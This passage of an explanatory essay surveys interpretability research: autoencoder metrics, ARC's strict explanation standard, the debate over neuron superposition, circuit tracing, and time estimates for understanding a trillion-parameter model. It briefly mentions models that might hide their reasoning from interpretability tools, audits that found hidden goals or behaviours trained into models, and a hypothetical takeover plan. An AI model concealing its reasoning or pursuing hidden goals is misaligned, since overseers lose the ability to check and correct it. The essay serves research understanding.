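For example, suppose a neuron has the values 2, 4 and 6 on three inputs. Guessing the mean, 4, every time gives squared errors that add up to 8. A reconstruction of 3, 4 and 5 gives squared errors that add up to 2, so it explains 75% of the variance. But this measure penalizes a large error more than a small one even when the small one matters more to the model's answer.

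Another approach is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how well it still predicts text. The error in those predictions is called the loss, and researchers compare it with the loss when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − loss of the intact model)

An OpenAI result from June 2024 shows how much the share of loss recovered can overstate what an autoencoder explains. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, at a layer about five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but that score is measured against setting all of these activations to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a model that predicts as well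 as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. This was 10% of GPT-4's own training compute, so the autoencoder in effect lost the improvement gained from the other 90%.

Neither 98.2% nor 10% measures how much of GPT-4 anyone understood. The autoencoder covered one layer, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that many of its features were hard to interpret. OpenAI thought a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Adding features may not be enough, however. A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their autoencoders' errors implies that, however many features they added, about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained with 32 features active at a time, and about 18% with 128 active. They suggested that some of what remains might be noise, or structure that features of this kind can't capture. The formula describes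 only autoencoders trained in this way, so another method might leave less unexplained.

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and found designs with less error than earlier ones for the same number of active features. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it is unclear what a lower but still non-zero error means. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

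A stricter measure relies on the written explanations alone. Researchers use each explanation to predict when its feature will be active, put the predicted values into the model and check how well it performs. A vague or wrong explanation makes the model perform worse. Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small with very simple explanations, each a list of short text patterns. The model did better than a weak baseline that predicts each token from the one before it. In late 2025 Gao wrote that every existing technique got "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests the field could devise, so researchers had to use weaker ones.

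### Replacing the model with a description

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, has one of the strictest definitions of full understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) defines an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, without sampling its answers. The smallest network in the paper has 10 parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. From the signs and sizes of the parameters, the researchers worked out that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, very close to the failure rate they measured.

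ARC also requires the explanation to be economical. It counts, in bits, the facts about the network that could have turned out otherwise. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters took 14 bits, and comparing pairs of coefficients took another 4. The explanation also relied on two near-coincidences, each with odds of about one in 2,048, which added 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training had done, so the explanation contains little that is unnecessary. This rule excludes explanations that list every case, because for a deep network the list would take far more bits than the parameters themselves.

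The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers. It is right 98.5% of the time, and the researchers understood its method well enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. They also put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but did not succeed. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. They also built a different network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the original, but could not match most of the original's neurons to those in their version. Building a network that performs as well as a model therefore doesn't necessarily explain how the model works.

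People might say they understand a language model even if it doesn't meet ARC's standard. Gao's next milestone is more modest than that standard. He wants to produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and hopes studying it would teach researchers how to produce an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, so Kimi K2 is nearly 9,000 times larger.

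### The argument over the goal

Researchers disagree about whether the two hardest end points are worth pursuing. Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argued in 2025 that it probably was not. Researchers have no known correct answer to compare their findings with, which would show what they have missed. Models seem to contain clean mechanisms surrounded by many special cases and half-learned rules, and a capable model might learn to hide its thinking from the tools. Nanda thought that testing a model's behaviour had equally serious flaws. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

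Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several. If one method catches 90% of problems and another independently catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. More will get through if both methods tend to miss the same problems, so a tool that looks inside the model can be valuable for catching different ones, even if it is no more accurate than a tool that checks the model's answers. Nanda made a large exception to his pessimism for research done by AI, because he felt unable to predict what would happen if AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability work. Ho and Amodei are counting on AI to do much of the work, and Nanda is unsure whether that would succeed.

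By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind had changed its goals. Nanda writes in the summary of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The team now chooses tasks that have a measurable result and bear on the safety of future AI, and it tries the simplest methods first. One critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that demanding a plan steers people away from important discoveries. The team conceded that this might be true and wanted part of the field to keep doing open-ended research, but it thought too many researchers already preferred such work because they enjoyed it.

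Gao defended the ambitious goal a few days later. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a patchy and sometimes misleading picture. A debugger, he argued, shows several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that understanding why a safety method works should help people tell whether it will keep working on future models. One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head, and that looking up only the relevant part might not be enough because something elsewhere in the model could invalidate the answer. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the payoff justifies the attempt.

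Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the approach starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a model with terabytes of parameters probably can't be explained in a paragraph, because if it could, a much smaller model could presumably do the same job. A shorter description would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control the model directly.

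Chris Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up. Ho makes a similar case in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, adding that researchers can run as many experiments on a model as they can afford. In 2025 he guessed that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, so the field's modest results might reflect how little work had been done. He also admitted that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can explain.

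These replies don't fully answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, because good access to a network doesn't guarantee that it has a short explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that a model's reasoning follows steps people can grasp. Their argument is strongest against replacing a whole model with a description and weaker against labelling, because individual entries in a very long catalogue can still be useful. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came after their article, counts against their claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". But it supports their alternative, because Lindsey's team changed a pattern of activity without explaining the neurons behind it.

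The argument was still open in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey on which Bengio was a senior adviser, treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six directions for the field. It lists the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

### Who has to understand

One person could not read a complete account of a trillion-parameter model. Twenty-word labels for Kimi K2's 94.6 million neuron poles would alone come to 1.9 billion words, or more than 60 years of full-time reading. An AI system could search the account and show people the relevant entries. That may be enough for finding problems, since people can check whatever the AI reports, but it is less satisfactory for ruling them out, because people would have to trust the AI when it reported nothing. A description that only another AI can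 follow would not meet the last end point.

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes how grandmasters have become stronger by studying with chess engines, although the best engines often choose moves that no person fully understands. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he finds this unacceptable, because he sees the goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

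Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tested whether people can learn some of what a network has learned. In 2018 she had shown that popular interpretation methods didn't explain how networks work. She later gave up on describing a whole network and tried to pass on part of its knowledge, as 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) recounts. She had grandmasters learn from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and drew on the idea from educational research that students learn best from material just beyond what they can do alone.

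Kim identified concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She then gave the grandmasters puzzles based on positions where AlphaZero had applied these concepts, without explaining the concepts in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would also want to be able to explain a new method to their colleagues.

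## Whether individual neurons have readable meanings

The main difference between short and long estimates is whether they assume that researchers can read a model's neurons as they are. If so, the neurons are the parts to be explained, and explaining them all in a trillion-parameter model is a huge but routine job. If unrelated features overlap in the same neurons, researchers must first find a reliable way to separate them, and nobody can say how long that will take. From about 2020, most of the field believed that features overlap. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that belief, published an essay arguing that it was largely a mistake.

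### The older case for superposition

The belief that many neurons have no single readable meaning owed a lot to an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues considered whether every neuron might yield an understandable concept if someone investigated it seriously, and concluded, "Alas, this is not the case." Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

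Superposition offered a reason why training would produce such neurons. If every concept needed its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains. The star of five arrows described earlier shows in numbers how overlapping gets around this limit. Suppose two neurons, A and B, take these values when one of five features is present:

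| Feature present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Citations | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Web requests | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Recipes | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tennis | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later neuron can compute 0.31 × A + 0.95 × B, which equals 1 for citations, 0.31 for Korean text or web requests, and −0.81 for recipes or tennis. If the neuron activates only when the result is at least 0.5, it detects citations without error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

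If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 0.1% of inputs, so the network is wrong about 0.1% of the time even if every coincidence causes an error. A network that gave each neuron a single feature could store only two of the five, and at least one of the missing three would appear in about 3% of inputs. Overlapping the features makes errors about 30 times rarer, so training should favour it.

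The neurons are hard to read because the arrangement of features is arbitrary. A network can place five features around the star in 12 ways, all of which work equally well. Neuron A is positive for Korean text, citations and tennis, but those three have nothing in common, and a network trained from a different random start might have grouped other features. A researcher would have to recover the five arrows, as a sparse autoencoder tries to do, rather than study neuron A for longer.

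### What sparse autoencoders delivered

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that earlier work on single neurons had missed. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. This is evidence for superposition in the same network that Cammarata later reexamined, but it may be weak. A curve at an angle between those of two existing detectors would activate both a little, so an autoencoder could find a direction for it even if the network had not packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

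In language models, autoencoders were for a time the default tool, and they produced the millions of features that Anthropic reported in 2024. Goodfire also relied on them, publishing autoencoder work on Meta's Llama 3 in September 2024 and on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that December. In October 2025 it described a practical application, a system built with the Japanese company Rakuten that used autoencoder features to detect personal information in text.

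By then the disappointments described earlier, from unstable features to weak results on practical tasks, were well known. Features are unstable partly because training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding the activations with fewer active directions. If a model represents "Korean" and "news" separately but the two often occur together, the autoencoder can use one active direction instead of two by giving Korean news its own. It may therefore list a combined feature that the model never uses. Many different lists can score about equally well, so the score can't be used to tell which one matches the model.

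The list of features can change with the autoencoder, which makes it hard to finish labelling them and affects time estimates. If a second autoencoder divides the same activations differently, the labels written for the first don't apply to its features. Axios noted in 2024 that researchers may also have to catalogue each language model's features separately. A neuron, by contrast, is part of the model, so two teams that study neuron 500 in layer 20 of Kimi K2 are studying the same thing.

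### The cat-and-car neuron, looked at again

Cammarata begins *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by revisiting the most famous example, the cat-and-car neuron, known as 4e:55 from its layer and position. The neuron responds to a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

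The new label explains more than the old one. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, which no one would predict from "cats and cars". Round shapes lower its value. Hindustan Times reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

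Still, the V shape may not fully explain what the neuron detects. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata said that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. Cat legs, part of the 2020 description, are also less obviously V-shaped than cat faces. The label "V shape" might therefore be too broad, just as "stop" was for a feature that needed "don't stop". As Head Topics describes it, the revision would narrow the claim without withdrawing it, but Head Topics is a site that republishes news and a weak source for the revision's wording.

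A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already pointed out that a model might use a limited number of concepts that people don't recognise. A direction that tracked entropy, for example, could look like a random mixture to a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics.

Cammarata also disputes the interpretation of the circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over several dog neurons. Researchers had thought that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons recovered it, as the later neuron recovers citations in the example above. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he doesn't know of another published example. Storing a feature is useless if the network never retrieves it, so if he is right, the best-known example of superposition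 in a circuit was not superposition.

Cammarata also trained new networks, which is the strongest part of the argument about images. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but changed its architecture, using later improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, they should have remained hard to interpret, because the network was no larger.

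Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, whereas superposition predicts that they would each pack in more unrelated features. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

These results come from networks that classify photographs, and a language model has to represent far more kinds of things. They also come from new networks, so they don't explain why the original had so many unreadable neurons. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find as they developed. He says they had spread too far into neighbouring concepts but had not picked up arbitrary ones.

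### How a neuron can come to respond to different things

Cammarata calls the usual pattern recursive generalization. His main example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also detected "diy", which contains those letters, and later still "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

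The idea goes back to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on. The paper describes a neuron in CLIP, a model that connects images with text, which responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The researchers found that most of the neurons they examined in one version of CLIP were easy to interpret. Cammarata writes that when he worked on that paper, he had not watched neurons develop during training. He now says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

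Recursive generalization and superposition both produce neurons that respond to several things. Under superposition, those things need not be related, and in the toy example a training run could have swapped tennis for recipes without any loss. With recursive generalization, the neuron came to respond to "diy" because it resembled what the neuron already responded to, so Korean text could not have taken its place. A researcher can look for that connection as a clue to how the model works.

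Sometimes it takes work to find what a neuron's inputs have in common. In a leading language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses encoded as strings of letters and digits. He thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr", and the Bengali turned out to fit the pattern too. Other neurons respond to things that have no ordinary name, such as the feeling of vindication when something cheap proves better than the costly version.

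Cammarata thinks that when a neuron appears polysemantic, the reason often lies more with the observer than with the neuron. Mowshowitz quotes his list of possible causes: bad tools, bad explanations, a badly trained network, recursive generalization and superposition. Only superposition requires researchers to untangle the network before they can study it. Tools and explanations are already getting better as AI improves, and modern networks mostly have the architectural changes that cleaned up InceptionV1.

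### How many neurons have one main job

The essay's main figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If Kimi K2 had the same proportions, about 85 million of its 94.6 million poles would have one main job, and 1.9 to 3.8 million would not yet be understood.

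Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says in a footnote that the figures depend on several choices. The most important is how far to look into weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic but weakly to stories about other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Counting the weak responses makes the neuron's meaning look broader. When he looked more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small.

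Errors in the tools can also make a neuron seem less interpretable than it is. The Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool looked only at the preceding text, so the neuron appeared to have unrelated functions as well. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is important, but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

He also writes in the essay that he and his colleagues found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and that a companion paper would give the details. That paper's main results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion parameters, which makes it one-eightieth the size of Kimi K3. The figures for trillion-parameter models therefore have much less published evidence behind them than those for Qwen.

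### From 1.7% to 70%

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. The two projects measured different things, so these figures do not show that the share of readable neurons grew 40-fold in three years.

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no correlation. About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only 0.2% did.

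A score of 0.7 is demanding because the description must account for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations (0.7² = 0.49). Suppose a neuron has one clear main meaning, but that meaning accounts for only a third of the variation, and the rest comes from weak activations on all sorts of text. Even a perfect description of the main meaning would score 0.58 and fail. The same neuron could pass the 2026 audit, which tested whether a neuron has one main meaning.

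The 2023 test could also fail a readable neuron because GPT-4 wrote a poor description or guessed badly from a good one. Both errors are more likely with a 2023 model than with today's, so the 1.7% depended on the AI tools as well as the neurons and the standard. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Qwen3-32B, where the comparison with 1.7% also changes the model under study. Someone could separate the causes by repeating the 2023 test on GPT-2 XL with today's AI models in place of GPT-4. The more neurons passed, the more of the improvement would be due to better tools rather than the looser standard.

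Sampling error is a much smaller problem. For a share of 70% in a random sample of 500, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.040,

or about 4 percentage points either way. The true share by Cammarata's standard is therefore probably between 66% and 74%, or somewhere between 203,000 and 227,000 neurons. A larger sample would narrow this range, but would do nothing about disagreement over what counts as one meaning. If a stricter judge rejected a third of the neurons that Cammarata accepted, the share would fall from 70% to 47%, which is a far bigger change than sampling could plausibly cause.

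### What the critics say

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. With enough effort, a person can find a theme that connects almost any two things. "Do it yourself" and "iy" are connected, but a researcher who wants to know what the neuron adds to a particular answer still needs to know which of them is present.

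Cammarata accepts part of this. He writes that the exact percentage depends on the threshold, for example whether one groups together closely related idioms in two languages. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters much more. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he suggests treating them as a group that belongs together. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is a catalogue, since an entry can list three meanings, but it is less convincing as a defence of the word "clean".

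Nanda also objects that, even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, knowing some of what a neuron does wouldn't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question. Jacob Hilton's objection is also about whole computations, and labelling more neurons can't settle either dispute.

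Chris Potts was more dismissive. He called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and has said that some readers took his claims too far. Leo Gao's view is known only secondhand. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz put him among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was "fine", while people outside the field were celebrating it.

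One likely reason for the cool reception is that some specialists had already gone back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, had shown that researchers could trace circuits through neurons without training an autoencoder. On a standard test of whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys are", Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. This matters because sparsity was the main advantage of autoencoders. Features would have been worth the trouble of extracting if explaining a behaviour had taken 100 features but 10,000 neurons.

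They also traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, a task that Anthropic had earlier explained with features from a trained replacement network. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. This supports Cammarata on whether neurons are usable in practice. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a step might be readable only from the whole set of neurons.

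### The tests published in November

Most of the evidence critics had asked for came out in the six weeks after the essay. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This partly answers the criticism that Cammarata ignored what neurons do when they are weakly active. But a small rise in loss can hide a real decline in ability, as the GPT-4 autoencoder showed, and the researchers did not alter the shared expert, which processes every token.

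They then looked at what each neuron does in the computations it takes part in, grouping its strong activations into modes according to which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used the result. For instance, one neuron has a mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were genuinely polysemantic, but even these had few modes.

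AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways. In one test, an AI judge used only a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a feature activates only on "don't stop", the incorrect label "stop" would probably still pass, because most random passages don't contain "stop".

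A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations, token by token, with values guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Vague descriptions probably wouldn't have made this possible, so it is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly. The results are weaker for lower activations, and Tigges and colleagues say they can describe stronger activations more precisely.

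Researchers outside Goodfire reached similar conclusions using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's running list of numbers. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 activates on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

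In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still add different concepts on different occasions. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would let researchers reuse what they learn in one layer when they study another. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

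Neurons have some of the same practical limits as autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons need no training beyond the model's own, so matching a trained method is a better result for them than it was for autoencoders.

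The clearest challenge to the new optimism concerns model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong author inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

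The number of neurons needed per token still rose with model size, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share needed fell. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Larger models may have narrower neurons that are easier to label, as Cammarata says, but each prediction involves more of them. For Kimi K2, keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts would leave 1,280 per layer, or about 77,000 per token. The shared experts would add at most 123,000 more. The true numbers could be lower, since the share tends to fall with size, but fully explaining one token would still involve a great many neurons.

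### What each answer would do to the timeline

If neurons are readable, the first stage of understanding Kimi K2 would be to explain a known number of neuron poles, 94.6 million. The time needed would depend on how much computation each explanation takes. An AI system can study each pole separately, so doubling the computing power would roughly halve the time. Researchers would not have to train an autoencoder for every layer or decide how many features to look for.

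If superposition is as common as most researchers believed before October, nobody knows how long the first stage would take. Kimi K2 could have anywhere from 28 million to 12.1 billion features, depending on the size of the autoencoder. A more serious problem is the lack of a method that finds the same features each time and doesn't miss any. Researchers spent most of 2023 to 2025 trying to build one without success. More computing power would let them test ideas faster, but they don't know how many ideas they would need to test.

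The evidence from November supports a view between the two, but closer to Cammarata's. Short descriptions work fairly well for the strong activations of most neurons in medium-sized models, though nobody has yet shown in the same detail that this holds at a trillion parameters. These descriptions may be good enough for labelling most of a model's parts. If so, the estimate would no longer include the years of work expected for untangling features.

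It would save less time for anyone who wants to rule out a hidden problem. If 3% of Kimi K2's poles stayed unexplained, and those poles were as common among the strongly active neurons as elsewhere, each token would pass through about 2,300 neurons that nobody understood. The weak activations would add to that number. Each of them matters little on average, but a few could matter a lot to a rare and dangerous behaviour, and a 2.9% rise in average loss would not show which ones.

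## From single neurons to whole computations

Even a complete set of correct labels wouldn't show which neurons a model uses to produce an answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and neurons for Dallas, Texas, capital cities and Austin are all active. The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have memorised the answer from its training text, so that the Texas neuron is active but has no effect on the answer. The labels are the same in both cases, so researchers have to find out which neurons affect which others to know which case it is.

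Josh Batson, who leads the circuits team at Anthropic, ran into this problem with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the 2025 talk *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, he said the team could see that the model had recognised the bridge, but not how it had done so or what it did with the information.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two processes that run side by side. One estimates the sum and the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. The researchers could not have learned this from labels such as "number near 36" and "ends in 9", or from the model's own explanation, which described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

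### How researchers trace one answer

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, describes the best-known method for finding such processes. The method explains one answer to one prompt at a time, in four steps.

Researchers first replace the model's feed-forward layers, which are hard to read, with a second network trained to imitate them, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts what comes out of a layer from what goes in, using only a few active features at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a single set of activations. Each feature reads a token's list of numbers at one layer and can add to it at several later ones. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* reports that the largest transcoder for its 18-layer test model led to the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. For the prompt under study, researchers therefore add corrections,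 called error nodes, wherever the imitation differs from the original. These make the totals match the original model exactly, but nobody knows what they mean.

Next, researchers run the prompt and trace how much each feature contributed to later ones. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt, which makes each contribution a simple product:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one

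For example, a Dallas feature with strength 5 and a connection of 0.6 to a Texas feature adds 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the Texas feature. If a feature for states adds 0.5 and an error node adds another 0.5, the total is 4, and three-quarters of it comes from Dallas. If the Texas feature then supplies two-thirds of the push towards "Austin", Dallas supplies ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of that push through the Texas feature. The error node supplies ⅛ × ⅔ = 1/12 of the push by the same route, and that part remains unexplained.

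The resulting graph is usually too large to read, so software removes the features and connections that contribute least to the answer. A person then groups similar features. In the Dallas example, Batson mentions one feature for discussions of Texas politics and another for phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas", both of which went into a group for Texas.

Finally, researchers test the graph by changing activations in the original model. When Anthropic's team replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised answer would not have changed this way, so the model was using the state. It may not have been using only the state, however. The graph also had a direct connection from Texas to "Austin", and Batson thought that "capital" and "Dallas" might be enough to produce the right answer without the intermediate step.

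### What a traced answer costs

In 2025, Anthropic's team made graphs of a model's computation and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even those graphs captured only a fraction of the computation. A person needed a few hours to understand each graph, even though the prompts were only tens of words long. If every graph takes three hours, whether or not it yields insight, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. The researchers also chose the prompts themselves, and random prompts from ordinary use might be harder.

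Long texts are a bigger problem. Three hours for a 30-word prompt is six minutes per word. At that rate, a 10,000-word transcript of an AI agent at work would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. The true figure could be lower because much of the transcript would reuse the same circuits, or higher because each word can depend on any of the words before it.

The number of prompts researchers need to study depends on how widely each explanation applies. The Dallas circuit probably also handles Oakland and Sacramento, but a single graph doesn't show whether it handles every American city or works the same way in a longer question. Researchers could find out by tracing a sample of related prompts, at a few hours each.

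Later work made several of these steps easier. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the May release of its software for use on open models, along with a website where people can explore the graphs. The library, *circuit-tracer* (PyPI), computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on the other features and the output, and lets users test the result by changing features. However, it needs a model that already has trained transcoders, and a person still has to interpret the graph.

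Tracing circuits through neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, also avoids error nodes, because a list of neurons reproduces a layer's output exactly. Tigges and colleagues automated some of the interpretation. The researchers measured other things, such as how few neurons a circuit needs, so it is hard to say how many human hours these advances save.

### Why connections could take most of the time

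Tracing prompts one by one never covers the whole model. The alternative is to explain each connection between neurons once, in a way that holds for every possible prompt. This is a much larger job than labelling neurons, because the number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Kimi K2's 47.3 million neurons form about 1.1 quadrillion pairs where the two neurons are in different layers, or 23 million pairs for every neuron.

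A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could calculate how strongly all the pairs connect in about 22 hours. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the 7,168 numbers in the list, so each pair needs about 14,300 multiplications and as many additions. All the pairs together need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The slow part would be finding out what the connections do. Suppose an AI system could explain a neuron or a connection in one second, working on one at a time. It would finish the neurons in 1.5 years. The time for the connections depends on how many of them matter:

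| Share of pairs that matter | Connections to explain | Average per neuron | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 billion | 23 | 35 years |
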